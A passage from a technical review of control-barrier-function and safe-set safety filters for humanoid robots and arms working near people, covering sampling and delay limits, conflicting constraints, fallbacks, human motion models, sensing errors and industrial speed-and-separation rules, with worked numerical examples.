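The proof assumes that the constraint is satisfied at every instant, but the filter checks it only once per cycle and keeps the command fixed until the next check. In the corridor with k = 2.85, suppose that the closing speed is 1.6 m/s, φ is just below zero and the planner commands full acceleration. The safe set algorithm allows this because φ is still negative. At 20 cycles a second, φ can rise by about 0.7 before the next check, so the edge of the safe set would have to lie 16 cm further out to compensate. At 1,000 cycles a second, 3 mm is enough. Pandya and Liu add a constant ρ to φ to provide this margin.

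Barrier functions have a related limit on λ. Over one cycle of length Δt, the rule φ̇ ≤ λφ lets a negative φ rise to about (1 + λΔt)φ. If λ is more negative than −1/Δt, this value is positive, so a single step may leave the safe set without breaking the rule. At 20 cycles a second, the limit is −20 per second.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, stay well below the limit. Their filter for a G1 runs at 50 cycles a second and lets the margin shrink by at most 35% per step. Because the linear constraint is exact only at the current pose, they also recompute the geometry at the pose each candidate command would produce. If a candidate fails this second check, the program tries a half, a quarter and an eighth of the step.

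Computing time also affects safety. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the quadratic program never took more than 0.75 ms, but the whole filter step took up to 14.6 ms. On the real robot, if the solver is late, the arm holds its last command and can use the late answer in a later cycle if it is still valid. This is reasonable near a fixed object such as a wall switch, but a person can keep walking toward an arm that holds still, so φ may keep rising until a new command arrives.

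Motors also add delay. Many humanoid filters choose joint velocities as if the robot reached them at once. Sun and colleagues name this as a limitation of their software, since motors with limited torque need time to change speed. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 20 cm during an extra delay of 0.1 s.

Lee and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. They simulated TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall that weighs about 100 kg, and made its limbs 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed. Both hands followed circles that passed through the robot's own torso. A standard barrier filter left about half of the collisions in place, whatever value of λ they chose. They then tightened the constraint to

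φ̇ ≤ λφ − ‖∇φ‖²/ε,

where a smaller ε gives a larger safety margin. With ε = 10 the collisions disappeared for λ between −1 and −30 per second. At −35 and beyond they returned, because the commands became jerky near the edge of the safe set.

The theory behind the extra term guarantees that the state stays within a set slightly larger than the original one, by an amount that depends on the size of the errors. Lee and colleagues had no bound on the errors in advance, so they followed a published guideline of starting with small values of ε and the magnitude of λ and raising them until the robot performed well enough. On the real robot, ε = 30 kept the hand clear of a box each time the operator steered the hand toward it. With ε = 50, the hand violated the constraint in all three trials, and the spheres representing the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm.

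### Constraints that conflict

The robot can always satisfy a single constraint if its motors are strong enough and affect φ at all, but two constraints may have no common solution. Suppose a second person walks up behind the robot in the corridor. The constraint for the person in front requires the robot to brake and the constraint for the person behind requires it to speed up, so no acceleration satisfies both.

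Humanoids face this problem constantly because each part of the body needs its own constraint for each nearby object. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) represents a G1 as 19 spheres. With 50 obstacles, this gives 950 body-obstacle pairs, plus 29 pairs of body parts that might hit each other. A single φ based on the smallest distance would be simpler, but moving the closest point away from one obstacle may push an elbow into another.

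Chen and colleagues describe three causes of infeasibility:

- A collision may be physically unavoidable, for example when something moves toward a robot that is already hemmed in.
- The constraints may be badly matched to the situation. A wrist between two shelves may be too close to both, so that each constraint demands movement toward the other shelf. The arm could slide out through the opening, but the constraints rule this out.
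- The pose may limit how fast a hand can retreat. A required speed that suits an outstretched arm may be impossible for a bent one.

They know of no method that designs hundreds of compatible energy functions for a robot of this size. One earlier technique for combining constraints took more than 1,000 seconds on a problem with four state variables and two constraints. They therefore give up the guarantee and try to keep violations small.

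The usual remedy is a slack variable s ≥ 0, an amount by which the command may break the constraint at a price:

minimize ‖u − u_ref‖² + p·s² subject to L_fφ + L_gφ·u ≤ ξ + s.

This problem always has a solution within the motor limits. However, it only penalizes violations of the constraint, so the robot may violate it even when a safe command exists. In the corridor example, the reference control breaks the constraint by 3.62. With p = 1, the best solution has the robot brake at 1.13 m/s² instead of the required 1.27, which leaves φ rising at 0.30 per second, although the motors could easily have stopped the rise. With p = 100, the remaining slack is below 0.005.

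Chen and colleagues avoid the trade-off by solving two problems in turn. Their projected safe set algorithm first finds the smallest total slack that makes the constraints compatible, ignoring the task. It then fixes that slack and finds the command nearest to the reference control. If the original constraints are compatible, the slack is zero and the robot satisfies them all. In eight simulated tasks, the algorithm matched the best trade-offs that the one-step version reached over a wide range of penalty weights, and it needed no tuning.

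The guarantee is still lost whenever the slack is positive, because nothing bounds the resulting violation. Chen and colleagues also gave every constraint the same weight and left better weightings to later work. This matters near people because equal weights penalize a violation toward a person's head no more than one toward a shelf.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, compared a penalty with a hard constraint on a remotely operated arm. Their system blends the operator's command with an automatic assistant's. If the operator steers left around an obstacle and the assistant steers right, the average may go straight into it, so the safety filter has to come after the blending. The hard constraint reduced the time spent too close to obstacles and increased clearance without hurting task performance.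 The guarantee is still only approximate, because the solver satisfies the constraint to within a numerical tolerance and the controller works in discrete steps.

### Deadlock

If a person stands between the robot and the loading bay, the reference control points straight at the person. The filter removes the forward part, and there is no sideways part, so the robot is deadlocked until the person moves. A planner has to find another route, because the filter computes only the control for the present moment.

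In Liu and colleagues' switching robot, which an operator steers through a headset, the filter blocks further approach when the tool reaches the edge of the safe set but does not move the tool away. An operator who keeps pushing would hold it there indefinitely. The system therefore treats continued pushing as a separate event and returns the arm to its starting pose, where it stays until the operator recalibrates it and gives an explicit command to resume.

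The filter does not act on the return motion. The switches and walls do not move, and a check beforehand confirms that the starting pose is at least 10 cm from the switch that the robot must not touch. If people were nearby, someone could step into the path of the returning arm, so the return motion would need a filter too.

### When no safe command exists

The controller has to send the motors a command even if the quadratic program fails. The simplest fallback is to send the reference control, which ignores the obstacle when the danger is greatest. This version produced collisions in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Because the simulated obstacles were not solid, the robot's limbs swung through them into empty space, where the constraints were easy to meet. That is the only reason this version appeared to have feasible constraints more often than the better methods.

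Other systems relax the constraints, hold the last command or switch to a separate backup controller. For an arm bolted to the floor, the natural backup is to brake and stay still. Stopping takes time and does not prevent a person from walking into the arm, but the arm can stay stopped indefinitely.

A humanoid often can't do this. If it freezes its joints in the middle of a step, its center of mass may not be above the foot on the ground, and then it falls. Standing still also takes continuous control. Lee and colleagues had TOCABI balance on one foot, with a controller that computed joint torques from the forces under the sole. When they removed those torques and left only the feedback that holds each joint near its commanded angle, the robot fell. A falling robot of that size is dangerous to anyone beside it, and a constraint on the distance between its hand and a person does not account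 for falls.

Humanoid designers generally handle safety and balance separately. Liu and colleagues filter only the arms while a balance controller keeps the robot standing. Lee and colleagues filter the motion of the whole body and pass the result to a second quadratic program, which treats the limits on contact forces as hard constraints and the filtered motion as a goal to follow closely. If the two conflict, balance takes priority, and the robot may not carry out the safe motion exactly. Lee and colleagues add that the robot may still lose its balance if the terrain or friction differs from the controller's model.

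### Humanoids and learned policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now run these filters on several humanoids, but the obstacles have seldom been people. In one exception, Sun and colleagues used an Apple Vision Pro headset to track a user's hands and treated them as moving obstacles for a real G1. The robot leaned and moved its arms away when a hand came too close, then went back to its task. In another demonstration, a remote operator steered the robot toward an object on a table while a second person reached for the same object, and the filter overrode the operator. The paper does not report the number of participants or a failure rate.

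In *Safe Human-to-Humanoid Motion Imitation Using Control Barrier Functions*, Cai, Abanes and colleagues (2026) also include a person in the constraints. A camera tracks someone's movements, a humanoid copies them with its upper body, and the filter prevents the robot from hitting itself or the person. They represent each body by seven capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and treat the person as motionless within each control step. In a worst-case benchmark, the capsules produced 72 constraints, while the coarser of two sphere models produced 705. All results come from simulation.

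| Study | Robot | What the filter had to avoid | People in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | G1, simulated and real | Spheres in simulation, hands on the real robot | Yes, close to the real robot |
| Chen and colleagues | G1, simulated and real | Spheres, a cabinet, the robot's own body | Operator only |
| Lee and colleagues | TOCABI, simulated and real | A box, the robot's own body | Operator only |
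| Liu and colleagues | G1, simulated and real | Switches, buttons and walls | Operator only |
| Cai and colleagues | Simulated humanoid | A tracked human body, the robot's own body | None near a real robot |
| Guler and colleagues | Robot arm | Fixed and moving obstacles | Ten operators in virtual reality |

The ten participants in Guler and colleagues' study reported more trust and a greater sense of safety with the filter. They were steering the arm, so we cannot tell from their answers how a bystander would feel or move. Liu and colleagues ran twelve rounds on the real robot with switches that carried no current. The operator reported success in ten, including every round in which the target switch had not changed. The robot never operated the wrong switch, even when the operator deliberately steered toward it.

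The second growing use is filtering the commands of learned policies, such as vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. Adding a filter after such a model requires no retraining. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two earlier examples, one that enforces collision avoidance and one that enforces semantic constraints, which depend on what an object is as well as where it is.

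A filter for manipulation also has to permit some contact, since a robot that avoids every object can't pick anything up. According to Liu and colleagues, *VLPSA* (2026) builds its safety functions while a Franka arm is working and removes the object the arm has to grasp from its map of obstacles. They also cite ConstrainedMimic, which places constraints around pre-trained motion policies on a real G1 but assumes the geometry of the surroundings is already known.

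Some hazards, such as spilling an open bag, have no convenient distance formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) learns the safety function from camera images. The filter has no simple linear constraint to project onto, so it compares many candidate actions. It can score thousands in 10 ms if a network rates them directly, but fewer than 50 if it must predict each outcome with a large vision model. In a test on a real arm, the unfiltered command sequence always spilled the bag. A filter that switched to a safe action only at the last moment allowed very little movement, a problem the smoother barrier constraint is meant to solve.

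*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) lets the user state the constraint in ordinary language. A learned critic estimates whether the next action would violate it. If it predicts a violation, the filter switches to a second learned policy trained to maximize safety. Both the energy function and the fallback are neural networks, so the invariance proof applies only if the critic's estimates are correct and the fallback policy can always keep the robot safe.

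## Where the human model enters the guarantee

Sampling, delay and weak motors can break the guarantee near a wall as easily as near a person. Near a person, the guarantee also depends on how the designer assumes the person will move next.

### The robot part and the human part

In the corridor, let velocities and accelerations be positive in the robot's direction of travel, so that a person walking toward the robot has a negative v_H. For φ = d_min² − d² − kḋ, the rate of change is then

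φ̇ = (2d·v_R + k·u) + (−2d·v_H − k·a_H).

The first bracket is the robot part and the second is the human part.

Suppose that d_min = 0.5 m and k = 1. The robot and the person are 1 m apart and move toward each other, the robot at 0.5 m/s and the person at 0.3 m/s. The closing speed is 0.8 m/s, so φ = 0.25 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.05, just outside the safe set. The robot part of φ̇ is 1.0 + u and the human part is 0.6 − a_H. If the safe set algorithm requires φ to fall at a rate of η = 0.1, the command must satisfy

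u ≤ −1.7 + a_H.

A camera can estimate the 0.6 from the person's current distance and speed, but no sensor can measure a_H, because it depends on what the person does before the next control cycle. If the designer assumes the person moves at constant velocity, then a_H = 0 and the robot brakes at 1.7 m/s².

The constraint depends only on how fast the person's movement raises φ, so the filter does not need a full forecast of where the person will go. In a wide space, a step sideways may hardly affect φ, while a step of the same size toward the robot uses up much of its braking capacity.

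### What the guarantee assumes

Pandya and Liu point out that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of the human. Let H(x) be the set of human motions the model allows when the joint state is x. Suppose the robot starts in the safe set, and in every state of that set some command within the motor limits satisfies the constraint for all motions in H(x). Then the joint state stays in the safe set as long as the person's actual motion stays in H(x). If the person's motion falls outside H(x), this guarantee no longer applies.

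The guarantee can still hold when the human model is inaccurate, provided the errors are on the cautious side. For example, if the person slows down when the designer expected constant velocity, φ falls faster than predicted. Only motion that raises φ faster than anything in H(x) can break the guarantee.

A designer could make H(x) very large, but a suitable command is then harder to find. With k = 1, the robot can meet the constraint on the edge of the safe set at closing speeds up to 1.05 m/s. If H(x) includes accelerations of 1 m/s² toward the robot, that limit falls to about 0.71 m/s. Covering closing speeds up to 1.6 m/s then requires a k of about 7.6 instead of 2.85, and the filter intervenes at 3.5 m instead of 2.2 m.

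Proofs about other properties also depend on assumptions about people. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) prove that the states of the interaction remain bounded when a wheeled robot moves among pedestrians. They assume that the pedestrians are "boundedly nonpassive", a control theory term meaning that their reactions can add only a limited amount of energy to the interaction.

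### A wrong model in the corridor

The table uses the same starting state and compares what the designer assumes with what the person does.

| Designer's assumption | What the person does | Robot's braking | Actual φ̇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Keeps a constant velocity | 1.7 m/s² | −0.1 |
| Constant velocity | Accelerates toward the robot at 1 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | +0.9 |
| Person backs away at 1 m/s² | Keeps a constant velocity | 0.7 m/s² | +0.9 |
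| Person backs away at 1 m/s² | Accelerates toward the robot at 1 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² | +1.9 |
| Person accelerates toward the robot at 1 m/s² | Keeps a constant velocity | 2.5 m/s² (limit) | −0.9 |

In the second row, the robot would have to brake at 2.7 m/s² to satisfy the constraint, more than its motors can deliver. Full braking would still stop the approach at 0.79 m, but the filter commands only 1.7 m/s² because it uses the constant-velocity assumption.

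The third row is more worrying because the motors were strong enough and the person did nothing unusual. Suppose the designer's assumption stays in the program and the planner keeps commanding a constant speed. In each cycle the filter counts the person's assumed retreat as part of the braking, but the person does not slow down, so the closing speed drops only from 0.8 to 0.67 m/s. After about half a second the filter stops braking, because the assumed retreat alone would satisfy the constraint. The gap falls below 0.5 m after 0.7 s, and the robot reaches the person after about 1.5 s. Full braking from the start would have stopped the approach with a gap of 0.87 m.

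### How much error each control law absorbs

Suppose the true φ̇ never exceeds the predicted one by more than e. In the corridor, if the person unexpectedly accelerates toward the robot at 1 m/s², then e = k × 1 = 1.

The safe set algorithm makes the predicted φ̇ at most −η whenever φ ≥ 0, so with a prediction error of e, the true rate is at most −η + e. If e is no larger than η, φ cannot rise above zero. If e is larger, φ may keep rising at a rate of up to e − η for as long as the error lasts, and the rule sets no upper limit on φ.

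The proportional rule used with control barrier functions makes the predicted φ̇ at most −αφ, where α = −λ in the notation used so far. The true rate then satisfies

φ̇ ≤ −αφ + e.

When φ exceeds e/α, the right-hand side is negative and φ falls. A robot that starts with φ ≤ e/α therefore keeps φ within that bound. In the example, with α = 2 and φ = 0.05, the proportional rule requires a decrease of 0.1, the same as the safe set algorithm. At larger φ, the proportional rule requires stronger braking than the safe set algorithm does.

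With e = 0.2 and α = 2, φ can reach 0.1. At the closest approach the gap has stopped shrinking, so ḋ = 0 and 0.25 − d² ≤ 0.1. The smallest possible gap is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 m instead of 0.50 m. With e = 1, φ can reach 0.5, which is more than d_min² = 0.25, so the bound permits contact. Raising α to 10 would restore the minimum gap of 0.39 m, but the filter would intervene later and brake harder, and the sampling rate limits how large α can be.

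In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) use the term "input-to-state safety" for this kind of guarantee, in which a slightly larger set stays invariant. The disturbance they consider is an error in the robot's own input. In the corridor, their result also applies to people, because φ̇ depends only on the difference between u and a_H. An unexpected acceleration of 1 m/s² by the person has the same effect as a motor error of 1 m/s².

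The bound has to apply to the error in φ̇, which may be much larger than the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. The command u = 0 is safe, but with a constant disturbance of 1, a system that starts at x = 2 leaves the safe set and x grows without bound. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect grows with x. Adding −x² to the command keeps x at or below 2.25.

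The added term works like the safety margin Lee and colleagues used on their humanoid, and it grows with the input's effect on φ. When an arm is in a pose where its joints have almost no effect on φ, the margin nearly vanishes, but a nearby person's movement can still raise φ quickly, so the term may not protect them.

Both rules require motors strong enough to carry out the commands they need. The safe set algorithm needs a command that lowers the predicted φ at a rate of η, with η ≥ e, in every reachable state with φ ≥ 0. The proportional rule needs a command with predicted φ̇ ≤ −αφ in every state with φ ≤ e/α. At φ = e/α, this means lowering the predicted φ at a rate of at least e. In the example, full braking lowers the predicted φ at a rate of 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, which is enough for e = 0.2 but not for e = 1.

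Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, calculate how large the extra margin can be within the motor limits. Their margin, ‖L_gφ‖²/ε, has the same form as the one on the humanoid, but ε may depend on φ, so the robot is less cautious far from an obstacle. A suitable command exists exactly when this margin is no larger than the capacity left over after the strongest command has met the ordinary constraint. In the example with α = 2, that leftover capacity is 0.8. If a margin of 0.8 were available in every state, an unexpected acceleration of 1 m/s² would leave an error of only 0.2, and the robot would again stay at least 0.39 m away. If no command within the motor limits can meet the ordinary constraint, no choice of ε helps. Li and colleagues choose ε before operation by checking a grid of states, with an added allowance for the states in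 between.

### What the human models assert

Human models differ in how they represent the person's next movement. The last column gives the braking that the safe set algorithm would require in the corridor example.

| Model | Assumption | Braking required |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The person stands still | None |
| Constant velocity | The person keeps the present speed and direction | 1.7 m/s² |
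| Bounded acceleration | The person may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in any direction | 2.7 m/s², above the limit |
| Bounded speed | The person may move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction | 4.3 m/s², above the limit |
| Goal and repulsion | The person heads for a goal and moves away from the robot | 0.7 m/s² if the repulsion is 1 m/s² and the goal adds nothing |
| Noisily rational | The person usually chooses good actions but may choose any | Depends on the required probability |
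| Learned | The person moves like people in recorded data | Depends on the forecast |

The stationary model sets the closing speed to 0.5 m/s, which gives φ = −0.25 and requires no braking. The filter therefore never becomes active, although the true φ is positive. The model is reasonable when the robot moves much faster than the person, but it gets worse as the person speeds up.

A limit on the person's speed, such as the one in industrial standards, can't be used directly in an energy function that contains the closing speed. If the person's velocity can change instantly, a_H and φ̇ have no bound, so the designer has to replace the measured speed in φ with the largest possible one. With 1.6 m/s, φ in the example rises from 0.05 to 1.35, so under this assumption the robot should have slowed down much earlier.

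These models, which Pandya and Liu call "human-in-isolation" models, ignore the robot's effect on the person. *Can I join you?*, by Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026), similarly leaves out the other party's reactions. An operator steers one simulated robot as a stand-in for a person, and the group of robots around it treats its motion as an outside disturbance. The group controller has access only to the steered robot's present state.

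Pandya and colleagues include a reaction. Their simulated person accelerates according to

u_H = −K(x_H − θ) + (γ/d²)(p_H − p_R).

In the first term, θ is the person's goal and K sets how strongly the person moves toward it. K is chosen to minimize a weighted sum of distance from the goal and effort over time. The second term points from the robot to the person, and γ sets its strength. The vector p_H − p_R has length d, so the repulsion has size γ/d. With γ = 1, the repulsion accelerates the person away from the robot at 1 m/s² when they are 1 m apart and at 2 m/s² when they are 0.5 m apart. A filter that relies on this law therefore leaves more of the braking to the person as the gap shrinks. If the real person has not noticed the robot, the model's error is largest at close range.

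This law resembles the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and colleagues developed to simulate crowds. That model combines a force toward the destination with repulsive forces from other people and walls. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) uses these forces to steer a robot rather than to predict people. Its repulsion decays exponentially with distance and so stays finite at contact, unlike γ/d. In trials in which ten men each walked toward the robot in a corridor, averaging the forces predicted over the next two seconds, assuming constant velocity, brought little benefit. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly with and without this prediction.

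People do not follow such laws exactly. Pandya and colleagues therefore have the robot assume that the person is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, when it works out which goal the person is pursuing. The probability of an action is

p(u_H | x, θ) = exp(β·Q(x, u_H, θ)) / ∫ exp(β·Q(x, u′, θ)) du′,

where Q measures how good an action is for reaching the goal θ, counting everything that follows from it. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks good actions. Suppose that there are only two possible actions and that their Q-values differ by 1. With β = 0 the person picks the better one half the time, with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 about 99%.

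The formula gives every action some probability, including a sudden step toward the robot. A filter that uses it therefore needs a probabilistic margin and can meet its constraint only with a chosen probability. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, object that such models assume people are approximately optimal decision-makers. This assumption rules out models that simply reproduce observed human movement. Researchers also have to infer the person's objective from behaviour, which remains difficult when several people interact.

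*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, a 2026 paper, trains a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, on recordings of real pedestrians. The model uses the recent interaction to generate many possible sequences of human movements, and the planner evaluates its safety constraints on these samples. The guarantee depends on whether the person in front of the robot behaves like the people in the recordings. A robot can also correct its model during the interaction, but the model may be wrong until the robot has observed enough of the person's movements.

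### Errors in sensing the person

Even a correct model depends on measurements of the person's position and speed. Pandya and Liu assume for simplicity that the robot has access to the person's true state. In the corridor, suppose the camera measures a gap of 1.05 m when the true gap is 1.00 m, and a closing speed of 0.7 m/s when the true speed is 0.8 m/s. The computed φ is then −0.15 instead of 0.05, and the safe set algorithm does not intervene. The proportional rule with α = 2 makes the robot brake at 1.17 m/s² instead of 1.7 m/s², so the true φ rises at about 0.43 per second.

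The error has such a large effect because the measurements are used to compute both φ and its predicted rate of change. In this case, the errors in both make the situation look safer than it is.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, published in 2020, requires a single command that is safe for every true state consistent with the measurement. If the camera can be off by 5 cm in distance and 0.1 m/s in speed, the true gap lies between 1.00 and 1.10 m and the closing speed between 0.6 and 0.8 m/s. With α = 2, the robot has to brake at 1.7 m/s², even though 0.6 m/s² would be enough if the true gap were 1.10 m and the closing speed 0.6 m/s. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the approach in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

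Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, criticize this method because a measurement-robust function may not exist even when an ordinary barrier function does. They treat a sensing error as an error in the command, since the robot executes the command that would suit a slightly different state. In the example, the difference is 1.7 − 1.17 = 0.53 m/s². They tighten the constraint by

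γ₁‖L_gφ‖ + γ₂‖L_gφ‖²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants chosen by the designer. If the command error never exceeds γ₁, the original safe set remains invariant. For a larger error δ, φ stays below (δ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). The method thus absorbs small errors completely, as a constant η does, and still limits the effect of larger ones. The designer needs a bound on the error to calculate the guarantee, but not to build the controller. However, the proof that a suitable function exists assumes unlimited motors.

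*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles sensing errors and motor limits together. It defines a smaller set for the estimated state, so that the true state is safe whenever the estimate is in that set. It also proves that a safe controller exists there.

Derajić tested a learned barrier function on a real robot in ten trials in which one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. The robot avoided a collision every time. In a representative trial, φ briefly became slightly positive as the pedestrians passed. Derajić lists noisy and delayed estimates of the pedestrians' states, wheel slip, and the time between control updates as possible causes. Training used radii 5 cm larger than those of the real robot and pedestrians, so a small positive φ did not mean contact.

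### How much avoidance to expect from the person

When two people walk toward each other, both usually adjust to avoid a collision. A robot that assumes the person won't adjust does all the avoiding itself, while one that assumes the person will adjust too much may hit them. Researchers call the division of avoidance between robot and person responsibility allocation.

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits the safety constraint among the parties. With an even split in the corridor, the robot and the person each contribute half of the required 1.7 m/s², so the robot brakes at only 0.85 m/s². A situation-dependent term can shift part of one party's share to the other, but the shares must still add up to at least the full constraint. The safe set is invariant if every party does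 its share, but φ rises at 0.75 per second if the person does nothing.

*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, by Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), defines responsibility differently, as a person's willingness to deviate from what they want to do. A joint optimization finds safe commands for all parties and weights each party's deviation by a separate penalty. The party with the lower penalty gives way more. The method infers the penalties that best explain how people moved in recorded interactions. The 2026 paper by Remy and colleagues replaces the single allocation of responsibility with a probability distribution over allocations, because people in the same situation may divide responsibility differently.

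The main argument for relying on people to make room is that a robot may otherwise be unable to move through a crowd. If the predictions for all nearby people together cover every path, the robot stops, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), even perfect predictions of each person's path do not solve this problem unless the robot also models how it and people make room for each other. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a widely used navigation method, originally assumed that each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) notes that a person's preferences can change during the encounter, so a fixed share may become wrong.

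Cosner and colleagues compared the options in 120 simulated traffic scenes based on recordings from Boston. The worst-case constraint and the learned split each had a safety violation rate of 0.83%, against 2.5% for the even split. That is one scene against three, so the difference is weak evidence. The drawbacks of the worst-case constraint were clearer, as cars using it covered less distance and spent 1.48% of the time off the road, compared with 0.54% for the learned split. Human drivers in the recordings broke the worst-case constraint 44% of the time. All the road users were vehicles, and pedestrians may share the work of avoiding collisions differently.

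There is also evidence that people avoid robots that do nothing to avoid them. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?* (Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues, 2016), seven volunteers crossed the path of a robot that moved straight ahead at 1.4 m/s and never reacted. The walkers avoided it in all 243 trials. They let the robot pass first in 58% of the trials. In 29%, they had been on course to pass first but gave up their lead, and they never switched from passing second to passing first. The average distance at the closest point was 0.83 m.

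A filter should not rely on this result. The volunteers knew that a moving obstacle might cross their path and had nothing else to attend to, whereas a worker carrying a box may not see the robot. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that the caution may have come partly from unfamiliarity with robots, so it could fade in a workplace where people meet them every day. They also warn that if the robot adjusts its motion too, it may cancel out the person's avoidance, as when two people step to the same side.

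Underestimating how much a person will cooperate slows the robot, while overestimating it reduces the person's clearance. A designer can therefore let the planner assume cooperation and give the filter a more cautious human model. In the corridor, the planner might choose a path that works if the person slows down. If the person keeps walking, a filter that assumes constant velocity still makes the robot brake at 1.7 m/s² instead of 0.85. In a dense crowd, however, the robot may still freeze, because the filter blocks any plan that works only if people make room.

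## Worst-case human motion and industrial separation rules

In the most cautious human model, the designer assumes only that the person's speed or acceleration stays below some limit, without predicting how they will move. The filter must then protect against every motion within that limit. Factory safety standards use this kind of worst-case model.

### A maximum over human motions

The safety constraint has to hold for the most dangerous motion in the set H(x), so the human part of φ̇ becomes a maximum:

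(∂φ/∂x_R) ẋ_R + max (∂φ/∂x_H) ẋ_H ≤ ξ,

where the maximum runs over all human motions ẋ_H in H(x).

In the corridor, the human part is −2d·v_H − k·a_H. If the person can accelerate at up to A in either direction, this part reaches its maximum, −2d·v_H + kA, when the person accelerates straight toward the robot. The robot then has to brake with A more deceleration than it would for a person moving at constant velocity.

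On an open floor, people can accelerate in any direction, but φ̇ is linear in their acceleration. The worst acceleration therefore points in the direction that raises φ fastest, and its contribution to φ̇ is A times the length of the gradient of φ with respect to the person's velocity. As a result, the program doesn't have to search through possible human motions, and the constraint remains linear in u.

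A limit on speed alone requires a different φ. The usual solution is to include in φ the distance the person could walk before the robot stops.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories traditionally enclose a robot with a light curtain that stops it as soon as somebody crosses the beam, as Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. If sensors track the person continuously, the robot can instead slow down as the person approaches and speed up again afterwards. Standards call this speed and separation monitoring. According to *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), external observer systems built into the workcell do the monitoring.

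The rules first appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. ISO (2025) incorporated most of that specification's requirements into its new edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. The new edition includes a mandatory annex on separation distance.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the protective distance as

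S_p = v_h(T_r + v_r/a_s) + v_rT_r + v_r²/(2a_s) + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot, v_r the robot's speed toward the person, T_r the robot's reaction time and a_s its deceleration. The first term is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The next two are the distances the robot covers while reacting and while braking. C is an allowance for errors in sensing the person.

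The robot obeys the rule if the current distance d₀ is at least S_p. Setting the two equal and solving the quadratic equation for v_r gives the highest speed allowed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_sT_r)² − 2a_s(C − d₀)) − a_sT_r − v_h.

The table uses C = 0.25 m, T_r = 0.15 s and a_s = 2.5 m/s².

| Distance | Limit if the person stands still | Limit if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s | Limit if the person approaches at 2.0 m/s |
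|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.60 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 0.43 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 2.15 m/s | 1.02 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 2.61 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 1.22 m/s |

At a separation of 1 m, the gap can shrink by 0.75 m before only the allowance C remains. A robot moving at 0.56 m/s needs 0.38 s to stop. In that time, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.60 m and the robot covers 0.15 m, so most of the protective distance depends on how the person is assumed to move.

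According to *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), this type of speed limit assumes that the robot keeps a constant speed while it reacts, that it then decelerates at a constant rate, and that the person's motion changes more slowly than the robot's. The last assumption matters if v_h is a measured speed, because a person standing still now may start walking before the robot stops. It matters less if v_h is fixed at the highest expected human speed.

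The energy function φ = S_p − d expresses the rule, since it is zero or below exactly when the robot obeys the speed limit. Once the brakes act, S_p shrinks at v_h + v_r + a_sT_r, while d shrinks at no more than v_h + v_r. φ therefore falls by at least a_sT_r per second, or 0.375 m/s in the example, however a person within the bound moves. A moving robot can always lower φ by braking, so the designer doesn't have to search for suitable coefficients.

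This argument no longer applies once the robot has stopped. If the person keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, they cover the remaining 0.25 m in 0.16 s, and an arm bolted to the floor may have nowhere to retreat. The rule therefore guarantees only that the robot stops before the person reaches it, not that the two stay apart. The rule requires nothing more of a stopped robot, but Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask what such a robot could do to remain safe when someone runs into it.

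### Where 1.6 m/s comes from

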